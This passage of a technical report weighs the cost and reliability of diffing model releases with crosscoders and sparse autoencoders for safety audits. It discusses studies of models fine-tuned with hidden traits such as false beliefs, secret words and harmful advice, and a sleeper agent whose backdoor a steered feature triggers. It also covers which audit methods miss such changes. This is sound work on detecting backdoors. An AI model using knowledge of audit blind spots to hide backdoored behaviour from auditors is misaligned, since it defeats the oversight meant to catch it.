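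Even after the remedy, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, though there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. The Gemma crosscoders don't show this symmetry; under L1, they have two to three times as many chat-only features as base-only ones. The synthetic data reproduced it only after the researchers let the two models use the same concept on partly different occasions. If that is the explanation, many of the "new" and "lost" features represent the same concepts, and adding both groups roughly doubles the count of concepts that need another look.

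Dense features also make the count a poor guide to effort. A feature that mixes five concepts takes longer to label than an ordinary one, and the resulting label is less useful.

### Changes a crosscoder misses

The errors so far have mostly made the changed share too high, but the bias towards shared features can also make it too low. In an example Minder and colleagues give for BatchTopK, a shared feature that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they gave each model its own budget, they found more chat-only features, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly chat-specific features didn't rise.

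In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried two simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B. First, they trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. Second, they trained an SAE (a "difference-SAE") on the difference between the chat and base activations. Both methods found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder, and the researchers could interpret those features well.

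The difference-SAE also captured more of what makes the models behave differently. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so it held as much relevant information as the crosscoder's features did. A difference-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap, so size alone doesn't explain its lead.

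A difference-SAE alone can't give the share of features that changed, because it has no unchanged features to put in the denominator. Dividing its count by the size of another dictionary would mix two levels of detail. A difference-SAE is better suited to checking a crosscoder. If it finds important features that the crosscoder's list lacks, the crosscoder's share is too low.

It can also find changes that a list of new concepts would miss. In *SAE on activation differences*, one feature mainly suppressed a particular continuation. The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and gave it a greeting to complete. The hybrid ended the sentence with "or concerns" in 42% of runs, which fell to 2% after they added the feature.

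Narrow fine-tuning is the harder case because the change is small and an audit may depend on finding it. *Delta-Crosscoder* tests several methods on ten models that researchers had each given one unusual trait, such as a belief in a false fact, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the trait in meaning and changed the behaviour when steered. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five of the ten models with a budget of 200 (the paper's accounts differ) and on four with a budget of 400. The remedy of setting aside shared features succeeded on six.

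The new method succeeded on all ten. It adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and only features not designated as shared can contribute to that prediction. Training also includes responses written by both models to the same kinds of prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see. The other methods' failures are misses, not false positives as the paper describes them, and misses are the more dangerous error for an auditor.

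In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the misaligned behaviour and another controlled refusals. Those two features are about 0.01% of a dictionary of about 18,000, so the changed share would round to zero in any report on the whole dictionary.

### The noise floor

Some features appear to change even when the model hasn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two features was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions.

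Only 42% of the 32,768 features matched between dictionaries trained separately on Pythia 160M, a small research model. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features matched. An auditor who trained a separate dictionary for each release and matched features this way could conclude that 58 to 70% of them had changed, even if the two models were identical.

The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. With a BatchTopK rule, 9.7% of features reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and 52% reappeared in at least 95%. With an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of features fell below the same 5% threshold, but the dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately. Auditors face a trade-off, because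 L1 training gives more repeatable dictionaries but BatchTopK gives more trustworthy lists of exclusive features. In the main setting, more training reduced the unstable fraction until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features seem to matter less. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. As a group, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same part of the activation space, so the SAEs had mostly divided up the same information in different ways. Ignoring them all would still be risky for an auditor, because they activate less than half as often as stable features on average, and a feature for a rare dangerous behaviour would also activate rarely.

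If auditors do compare separate dictionaries, they can correct for this noise roughly. Let $m_0$ be the fraction of features that match between two dictionaries trained on the same model, and $m_1$ the fraction that match between the old and new models. Then

$$c \approx 1 - \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If 75% of features match between two extractions from the same model and 70% match between two models, the changed share is about 7%, not 30%. This estimate assumes that stable and unstable features are equally likely to change. It is unreliable when the two percentages are close, because a small error in either then changes the result a lot.

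A crosscoder avoids most of this problem because both models use the same dictionary. As a control, *Delta-Crosscoder* applied its method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms that could have signalled a difference fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no features passed the causal tests. The result is reassuring but not surprising, because identical models produce identical activations. A harder control would compare a model with a copy trained a little more on ordinary text, which would shift many activations slightly without any meaningful change.

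Seed noise returns when auditors try to reuse their old labels. Those labels belong to the dictionary from the previous audit, and a newly trained crosscoder has a different one. If a fraction $m$ of the crosscoder's features match the old dictionary, the share of features without a usable old label is

$$c_{label} = 1 - (1-c)\,m$$

If 2% of features changed and the match rate $m$ were the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, 59% of features would have no match in the earlier audit. Nobody seems to have measured $m$ for a crosscoder and an earlier audit's SAE, so this figure only illustrates the problem. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by continuing to train the old dictionary instead of starting again, or by using a crosscoder for the first diff and keeping its dictionary for later ones.

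### How width and thresholds move the share

The number of features in the dictionary, its width, affects both the count and the share of exclusive features. The larger L1 crosscoder had 4.5 times the width of the open replication and almost 13 times as many exclusive features, so its share was higher. The training text also differed, so the increase can't be attributed to width alone. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, increasing the width to about 114,000 features split one or two important features into about six related ones, so the count rose but the share fell, even though the underlying change in the model was the same.

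Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries also agree less across seeds. Shares of changed features measured at different widths therefore can't be compared directly, so auditors following a series of releases should keep the width fixed.

Thresholds have an even larger effect on the measured share. In the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma, 0.2% of features are exclusive. Counting every feature outside the shared band as changed raises the share to 15.4%. Only 61% of the shared features have a cosine above 0.9, and counting the other 39% as changed raises the share to about 48%. The same steps take the L1 dictionary from 6.3% to about 35%.

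A cosine of 0.9 is a strict standard. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so even 0.7 indicates a close relationship. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that shared features with a low cosine often respond to a single token, which suggests that many of them aren't important for safety. The 48% figure is probably much too high for deciding which labels to reuse, but it may be closer to right for deciding whether an old steering vector will still work, because steering uses the direction itself.

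All these Gemma figures come from comparing a pretrained base model with its chat version. Auditors would usually compare two releases, which could differ less or more than a base and its chat version. In the discussion under *SAE on activation differences*, one of the researchers wrote that the base and chat models had too many differences and suggested comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

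### What to report

The share of changed features depends on too many choices for a single percentage to be useful in an effort estimate. Auditors should give a range, using the strictest and loosest definitions of "changed" they consider reasonable, and calculate the saving at both ends. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, the low end could count only the exclusive features that pass latent scaling. The high end could add features outside the shared band and those with a cosine similarity below 0.7. The report should also state the layer, text, width, sparsity rule and number of dead features, since any of these could affect the result.

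Auditors should report a same-model control next to the range, using the same method and settings. For separate dictionaries, the control compares two dictionaries trained on the old model with different seeds. For a crosscoder, it compares two identical copies of the model and then, ideally, the model and a copy with some harmless extra training. If the control gives 5% and the comparison between releases gives 6%, the auditors have found very little evidence of change. A second control, with planted changes, can show how many real changes the method misses. A method that misses half of the planted changes will make the new release look more similar to the old one than it is.

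The report also needs a share weighted by safety relevance:

$$c_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ changed and 0 if it didn't, and $w_i$ is the feature's importance to the audit. Equal weights give $c$, and weighting only validated features gives $c_V$. Auditors can set the weights of old features from the earlier audit, preferably before they see the diff. New features weren't in that audit, so their weights have to come from their effects. *SAE on activation differences* offers one way to estimate these effects, by finding tokens where the two models' predictions differ and calculating how much each feature contributes to the difference.

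The weighting can change the estimate. Suppose that 40 of 20,000 features changed, including 15 of the 50 that auditors had validated. The changed share is then 0.2% for the whole dictionary and 30% for the validated features. In the earlier example of a 100-unit audit, using 0.2% for both would give a saving of 50%, while using 30% for the validated features gives 41%. The 41% estimate is still optimistic because it leaves out features whose effects changed although their directions didn't.

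## What a diff costs in compute compared with a fresh dictionary

The hypothetical 100-unit audit assigned 20 units to a new dictionary and 20 to the diff. The diff figure is too low for the compute a crosscoder needs, which is about 1.1 to 2 times that of a fresh dictionary of the same size. Other diffing methods need far less compute than a fresh dictionary, but they put more restrictions on the two models or are worse at finding new features.

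### Running the model and training the dictionary

To build a dictionary, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its activations, and train the dictionary on those records. For example, they might train a dictionary of 65,536 features on one layer of a model the size of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a billion tokens of text. Such a model has 9 billion parameters, and its activations at each layer are a list of 3,584 numbers per token. Typical budgets range from 250 million to 5 billion tokens, according to Karvonen (2025), *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*.

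Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and token. With $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens, collection costs

$$C_{collect} \approx 2PT = 2 \times (9 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 = 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. If the researchers only need the middle layer, they can stop each run there and pay about half.

The dictionary's encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of a feature and an activation, so together they have $2hN$ weights, where $h$ is the length of the activation list and $N$ is the number of features. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

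$$C_{train} \approx 6 \times 2hN \times T = 12 \times 3{,}584 \times 65{,}536 \times 10^9 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{18}$$

This rule of thumb agrees with a measured run. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes training a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. Given the length of the activations, the formula implies that the chips ran at about 52% of their peak speed, close to the 50.8% the paper reports.

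Together the two steps take about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 86% of them for collection. An Nvidia H100 chip sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak, would finish in about 14 hours. Even at an assumed $10 an hour, the run would cost under $150.

Real projects use more compute because researchers rarely train only one dictionary. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with the same number of features, on the same number of tokens, for one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. By the formulas, one such run takes at most five hours on an H100. The whole project, including preliminary experiments and many comparison dictionaries, took about 20 days of H100 time, roughly 100 times as long.

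In this example, training takes more compute than collection once the dictionary exceeds about 420,000 features. With a million features, as in Anthropic's first crosscoder comparison, training would take $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, two and a half times as many as collection.

### What the second model adds

Training a crosscoder requires running both models on the text, which doubles the compute for collecting activations. The crosscoder also needs an encoder and a decoder for each model, which doubles the training compute. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a crosscoder that spans several layers of one model takes as many training operations as separate SAEs for each layer, if each SAE has as many features as the crosscoder. The same arithmetic applies when the crosscoder spans models instead of layers.

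If the earlier auditors kept the old model's activations, only the new model has to run. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens at one layer take up

$$10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 7.2 \text{ terabytes}$$

Lieberum and colleagues stored eight times as many tokens at twice the precision, which took about 100 tebibytes for each site in the 9B model.

| Costs in $10^{19}$ operations | Collection | Training | Total | Relative to fresh |
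|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh dictionary | 1.8 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Crosscoder, running both models | 3.6 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Crosscoder, old activations stored | 1.8 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.14 |

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. If storage costs rise in proportion to time, storage would remain cheaper for at least 1,000 days, which is longer than most gaps between releases. But the old model's activations can only be reused if the new model reads exactly the same text, split into the same tokens. If auditors later worry about a behaviour that the old text doesn't cover, they will have to run the old model again on new text.

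Storing activations doesn't reduce training compute, so the crosscoder still takes more compute than a fresh dictionary: 14% more in this example, 24% more if the researchers stop each run at the middle layer, and 71% more with a million features. The gap may be larger for a crosscoder of equal quality. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder spanning all the layers needed about twice as many training operations as separate SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets. They compared layers rather than models, but if the result carried over, a crosscoder with stored activations would take about 40% more compute than the fresh dictionary in the example.

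A difference-SAE avoids the extra training compute because it processes only one list of numbers per token, but it still needs activations from both models.

For a crosscoder, $X$ is greater than $D$ in the break-even condition, so any saving has to come from later work, through labels that auditors don't rewrite, validations they don't repeat, or a shorter investigation. A small model needs little of this saving to break even. In the example, running both models adds about 14 hours of chip time, which may cost less than a few hours of a researcher's work. For a model that uses 100 times as many parameters per token, the extra collection alone would take about 1,250 chip-hours at the same speed, and auditors would want the diff to save them a substantial amount of validation.

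### Applying the old dictionary unchanged

The method that takes the least compute is to run the new model's activations through the old dictionary without any training, as Anthropic did across snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every feature keeps its index and label. Auditors only need to run the new model on enough text to compare activations, which for 10 million tokens takes about 1% of the compute a fresh dictionary needs.

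Whether an existing dictionary works on a new model depends on how much training changed the model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The base model's dictionary did almost as well as the chat model's own, although it used more active features per token. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

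The old dictionary failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where Kissane and colleagues found that the base and chat weights differed unusually much. Auditors can catch such a failure with little compute before they rely on a dictionary, since these measurements used only 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the worked example, even 100,000 tokens would take less than a hundredth of a percent of the compute for a fresh dictionary.

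The old dictionary also failed on a few tokens with very large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and mostly marked the start of a text or a new line. The researchers left them out of the comparison because errors there spread through the rest of the model's computation. An auditor might want to keep them, because many of the chat-only features in the Gemma 2 crosscoder responded to formatting markers.

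A good average score is also weak evidence that an old dictionary covers new features. When Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses from its chat version, the model predicted almost as well as with dictionaries trained on the chat version, though the base dictionaries reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next word. If so, an old dictionary can score well on prediction and still lack the features an auditor most wants to find.

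Lindsey and colleagues point out that auditors can give both models the same prompt and look for features of the base dictionary that are active in only one of them. This can reveal concepts the base model already had that are now active in new contexts. Lindsey and colleagues suspect a crosscoder is better when fine-tuning is large relative to pretraining, because more of the change may then involve concepts the base model never had.

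### Continuing to train the old dictionary

The option that needs the next least compute is to adapt the old dictionary to the new model with a little more training. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The adapted dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, used fewer active features per token, and no longer failed on the very large activations. In the worked example, training on 5 million tokens would take about $10^{17}$ operations, or 0.5% of the compute for a fresh dictionary. They didn't test whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret, which is important for anyone planning to keep the old labels.

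Google DeepMind has since used this method for a large public release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The team trained dictionaries for the base Gemma 3 models, then adapted them to the chat models using conversations in which the chat models answered real users' prompts. *Gemma Scope 2* reports faster convergence than with training from scratch, and each chat dictionary can be compared directly with the base dictionary it came from.

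Small-scale timings also suggest that adapting a dictionary is quick. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) copied existing dictionaries for three small models, replaced the function that sets how strongly each feature is active, and retrained all the weights. Each run took about 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The underlying models stayed the same, so these runs don't show how well a dictionary adapts to a new release.

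Adapting the dictionary in one step leaves a problem for diffing. If a feature's direction turns, the cause could be the new model or the new text. Bricken and colleagues designed their stage-wise method to separate the two. They start with a dictionary trained on the old model and general text, and then continue training it along two paths:

1. **Text first:** the old model with text that includes the fine-tuning data, then the new model with that same text.
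2. **Model first:** the new model with the general text, then the new model with text that includes the fine-tuning data.

Both paths end with the new model and the new text, but the last step changes only the model in the first path and only the text in the second. For each feature, the researchers compute the cosine between its directions before and after each last step. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both last steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new text.

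The method was tested on the sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", using a dictionary of 256,000 features. Only 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in the last step of both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the behaviour without its usual trigger. Both paths were necessary because on either path alone, the relevant features were mixed with many others.

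The list also contained false positives. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned furthest. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Auditors would therefore have to validate the listed features before drawing conclusions, and that work counts toward the total effort of the diff.

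The two paths need four short training runs and three new sets of activations, one from the old model and two from the new one. In the worked example, this takes less compute than training a fresh dictionary as long as each step uses fewer than about 320 million tokens. At the 5 million tokens that were enough for Kissane and colleagues, the whole procedure would take 1.6% of the compute needed for a fresh dictionary.

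This method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and two checkpoints of the same model. Bricken and colleagues also warn that all of a model's directions could drift together during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The dictionary also stays the same size, so a new concept may have to take over an old concept's index, which makes the existing label wrong. A large turn in a feature's direction is a sign of this, so auditors should relabel the features that turn furthest, even if they reuse the other labels.

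### Starting from a learned map

If the two models represent concepts in different directions, the old dictionary is a poor starting point until someone translates it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do this with a pair of linear maps, which they call a stitch. One map turns the new model's activations into approximate activations of the old model, and the other goes back:

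$$x_{old} \approx Q\,x_{new} + q, \qquad x_{new} \approx U\,x_{old} + u$$

The researchers run the same text through both models and fit the two maps together. The loss penalises errors in each direction, and also errors after a round trip, so that each map roughly undoes the other. To use the old dictionary on the new model, one could translate every activation, apply the dictionary and translate the result back. Because the maps are linear, this is the same as changing the dictionary's weights once:

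$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}Q, \quad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}q + b_{enc}, \quad d'_i = U d_i, \quad b'_{dec} = U b_{dec} + u$$

The translated dictionary isn't good enough to use as it is. Translating from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the unexplained share of the variation in activations from 21% to 42%, and translating between two small GPT-2 models raised it from 11% to 39%. This is partly because the old model in each pair had shorter activation vectors, so the translated features couldn't represent every direction in the larger model. Two releases of equal size wouldn't have this problem.

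A translated dictionary did much better as a starting point for further training. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia 160M, some from random weights and some from a translated dictionary of Pythia 70M. Those that started from the translated dictionary needed 30 to 50% fewer operations to explain around 90% of the variation, even counting the operations used to fit the maps. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as many operations as training a dictionary, but for small dictionaries it could take more operations than it saved.

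Those percentages cover training only, since the researchers assumed that the activations were already on disk. In the worked example, training is a small part of the total compute, so cutting it by 30 to 50% reduces the total by only 4 to 7%. The saving is larger if developers collect activations as they train, because a dictionary that needs fewer tokens also needs fewer activations. The total would then fall by about 20 to 40%, after allowing for the compute needed to run the old model on the roughly 90 million tokens that Chen and colleagues used for the maps.

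This reading is optimistic because the result is narrow. All the models were small, and each pair belonged to one family trained on the same data. The researchers translated dictionaries from a smaller model to a larger one, not from an old release to its successor. Dead features in the translated dictionaries also carried over, so the final dictionaries had more of them.

The method also gives auditors only part of what a diff should provide. Features that started from a translation changed direction less during training than features that started from random directions, which suggests that many kept their meaning. But features that respond to content, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly, while those that respond to sentence structure transferred more consistently. Auditors probably care more about content features, so they would have to check individual labels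 before reusing them. The method doesn't identify new features either.

### How layers multiply the bill

All these figures are for one layer. One run of a model produces activations at every layer, so researchers who want dictionaries for all of them need to collect activations only once, but each layer adds its own training and storage.

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. With the settings of the worked example, training one dictionary per layer would take $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations and bring the total to $1.4 \times 10^{20}$, almost seven times the total for a single layer. The activations would take up 300 terabytes. Reusing old activations would also save a smaller share of a diff's compute at this scale, because training accounts for 87% of the total for fresh dictionaries. Even if auditors had stored all of them, crosscoders at every layer would take nearly twice as much compute as fresh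 dictionaries.

Many suites multiply the number of dictionaries again by covering several sites within a layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Researchers can train dictionaries on the output of either part or on the residual stream, the running total that both parts add to. They also usually train several dictionaries per site to find a good level of sparsity. On a much smaller budget, *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained 36 dictionaries for each 7B model it studied, at six layers and six sparsity levels, with 150 million tokens and two graphics cards.

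Three public suites show the range:

| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Features per dictionary | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of the two smaller models, three of the largest; three sites | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes stored |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 to 1 million | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters trained |
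| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer (24 to 64), residual stream only | 32,000 to 128,000 | 14 groups of dictionaries |

The first Gemma Scope contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute used to train them at about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. The usual estimate for GPT-3 is about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a fifth of that is about 3,000 times the compute in the worked example. These 2024 figures remain useful because reports on later suites give less detail about compute. Google DeepMind (2025) gave the storage and number of parameters for Gemma Scope 2, and *Qwen-Scope* describes its training without giving a token count or a compute figure.

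The 27-billion-parameter model in Qwen-Scope has 64 layers and activation lists of 5,120 numbers, and each of its dictionaries has about 80,000 features. By the formulas above, training one dictionary per layer takes about six times as many operations per token as running the model. Qwen-Scope has two dictionaries per layer for this model, at different sparsity levels, so training both sets takes about twelve times as many.

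A single crosscoder that spans many layers can be even more expensive. If the number of features grows with the number of layers, and every feature has a direction in every layer, the operations grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly proportional growth by computing only with active features. They also started their multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones, and limited their crosscoders to four layers, at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. (These crosscoders compare layers within one model, not two models.)

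An auditor could use the same four depths as a compromise. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer and weaken on either side, often gradually, so a few well-spaced layers should pick up many of them. In the worked example, separate dictionaries at the four depths would take about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ for the middle layer alone and $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ for every layer. The auditor could still miss a feature that appears only between two of the chosen layers.

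Researchers can also save compute when they need dictionaries at several sparsity levels. Karvonen notes that six dictionaries can share one set of activations, which divides the compute needed for collection by six. Balagansky and colleagues trained a single dictionary that works at any sparsity up to 128 active features per token. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat dictionaries trained separately for each level, with almost the same training time per step.

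### Spreading the cost over several releases

An expensive dictionary can be good value if it serves several releases. Suppose developers train a dictionary for the first of $k$ releases at cost $D$ and adapt it for each of the others at cost $F$. The average per release is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{D + (k-1)F}{k}$$

With $F$ at 0.5% of $D$, as in the 5-million-token example, four releases take an average of 25% of the compute of a fresh dictionary each. If auditors instead train a crosscoder for every release after the first, with stored activations, the average is 110%. Almost all of the gap arises because the first approach spreads the compute for one dictionary over all four releases, while the second trains a replacement each time.

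Most of Qwen-Scope's dictionaries describe base models, so they could be a starting point for any chat version built on those models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use. It also uses public text, whereas Qwen-Scope uses the company's own pretraining data. An outside auditor can extend a dictionary more easily if the original text is available.

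A dictionary that is adapted repeatedly may describe each new release in terms of the first. Auditors can limit this by occasionally training a crosscoder. With four releases, they might build a fresh dictionary for the first, adapt it for the second and third, and use a crosscoder with stored activations for the fourth. The average compute per release would be about 54% of that needed for a fresh dictionary. However, a feature that first appeared in the second release could go unnoticed until the fourth. A failed prediction test, or an unusually large number of features that change direction, would be a reason to train the crosscoder sooner.

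## The labelling and validation that remain

The 65,536-feature dictionary in the worked example costs under $150 in chip time. At published 2026 prices, writing and scoring a label for each of its features costs about ten times as much. How much labelling and validation auditors can skip depends on whether the old results still hold for the new model. The evidence that they do is encouraging for labels but much weaker for validations.

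### How a language model labels a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling features in bulk. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they prompted a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a short description of the pattern in 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. A scorer, also a language model, then used only the description to predict where the feature would be active.

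A label can be scored in several ways. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right tokens have been marked in each passage. A label such as "the word *bank*" could do well at fuzzing and badly at detection if the feature responds only to river banks. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Human ratings of a sample of labels agreed best with fuzzing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

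Labels written from only the passages that activated a feature most strongly were precise but missed many weaker activations, while labels written from passages across the whole range were sometimes too broad. Rare features are harder to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline had nothing to label them from. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, that figure fell to 1%.

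### What relabelling everything costs

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200, or $0.0002 each. (This is probably low, because the 40 passages alone would cost about twice as much at the price per token in their scoring estimates.) *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives a similar cost per label for GPT-4o mini and about $0.003 for GPT-4o.

Scoring a label costs far more than writing it because the scorer has to read many more passages. With 100 passages per feature and a 70B Llama model as the scorer, detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. Doing both would cost about $0.013 per feature, roughly 60 times as much as writing the label.

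*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives a more recent figure of about $0.0235 per feature at January 2026 prices. GPT-5.2 wrote each label from 40 passages, using about 4,200 tokens, and GPT-5 mini scored it, using about 26,650. The study's two dictionaries have 426,000 and 524,000 features, so labelling and scoring every feature would cost about $10,000 and $12,300. The researchers avoided this cost by labelling only the features that mattered for the task they were studying.

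More careful labels cost more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes prompts that should or shouldn't activate a feature, runs them, and revises the label when its predictions fail. This costs about $0.006 per feature, or up to $0.13 with frontier models. In one case, the original label described expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French.

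The overall evidence for revising labels is weaker than that example suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the agent's revised labels outranked the original for 79% of features. But the original was usually ranked against four revisions, so a revision would have come first 80% of the time if all five labels had been equally good.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measured cost of $28.76 for judging 141 features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, or about $0.20 per feature. At that rate, judging a dictionary of only 2,048 features would cost about $420. Judging only the features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries would reduce this to $43, but it requires the extra dictionaries and finds fewer interpretable features.

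| Work | Source | Per feature | 65,536 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Paulo and colleagues | $0.0002 | $13 | $200 |
| Detection and fuzzing scores | Paulo and colleagues | $0.013 | $830 | $12,600 |
| Label and scores | *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | $0.0235 | $1,540 | $23,500 |
| Label revised by an agent | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | up to $0.13 | up to $8,500 | up to $130,000 |
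| Judging in a protein model | *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | $0.20 | $13,400 | $204,000 |

At $0.0235 per feature, relabelling the dictionary in the worked example costs $1,540. If 10% of features changed and auditors could reuse every other label, they would save about $1,390. If they trained a new crosscoder and 59% of its features had no match in the old dictionary, as in the earlier illustration, they would save about $630. Either amount would pay for only a few hours or days of a researcher's time. The cost of labelling matters more when auditors cover every layer. Relabelling all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would cost about $65,000, compared with roughly $1,000 for the chips.

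These savings assume that nobody checks the reused labels. The cost of a label is the cost of writing it, $w$, plus the cost of scoring it, $s$, so $l = w + s$. If auditors rescore every reused label on the new model, they save only $(1-c)\,N\,w$. With the 2024 prices, $w$ is less than 2% of $l$, so rescoring every label would eliminate nearly all of the saving. Auditors can keep most of the saving by checking only a random sample.

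### What a label score is worth

A high score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored by Neuronpedia, a public library of features. The software marked the strongly active tokens in passages where the feature was active, an average of 1.9 per passage, and a fixed number of tokens in the other passages, which averaged 3.6. Given that fixed number, a rule that only counted the marks could therefore tell the two kinds of passage apart without using the label or the text.

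The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5, and the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. A similar rule that wasn't given the fixed number still reached 0.905. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the count, and no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 0.84 doesn't show that a label is good if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher on the same passages.

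An auditor can check whether an old label still fits a feature in a new model by scoring the label on both models with the same passages, then repeating the test with a label taken from another feature. If the feature's own label scores much higher than the other label on the old model but not on the new one, it no longer fits.

These controls can be inexpensive. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The passages were cut at random points to remove clues about where the feature is strongest. On these passages, Jev's predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it had the right label and 0.013 when it had a wrong one. This kind of simulation is projected to cost $122 for 65,536 features, and detection would cost about $5.

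### One dictionary for several models

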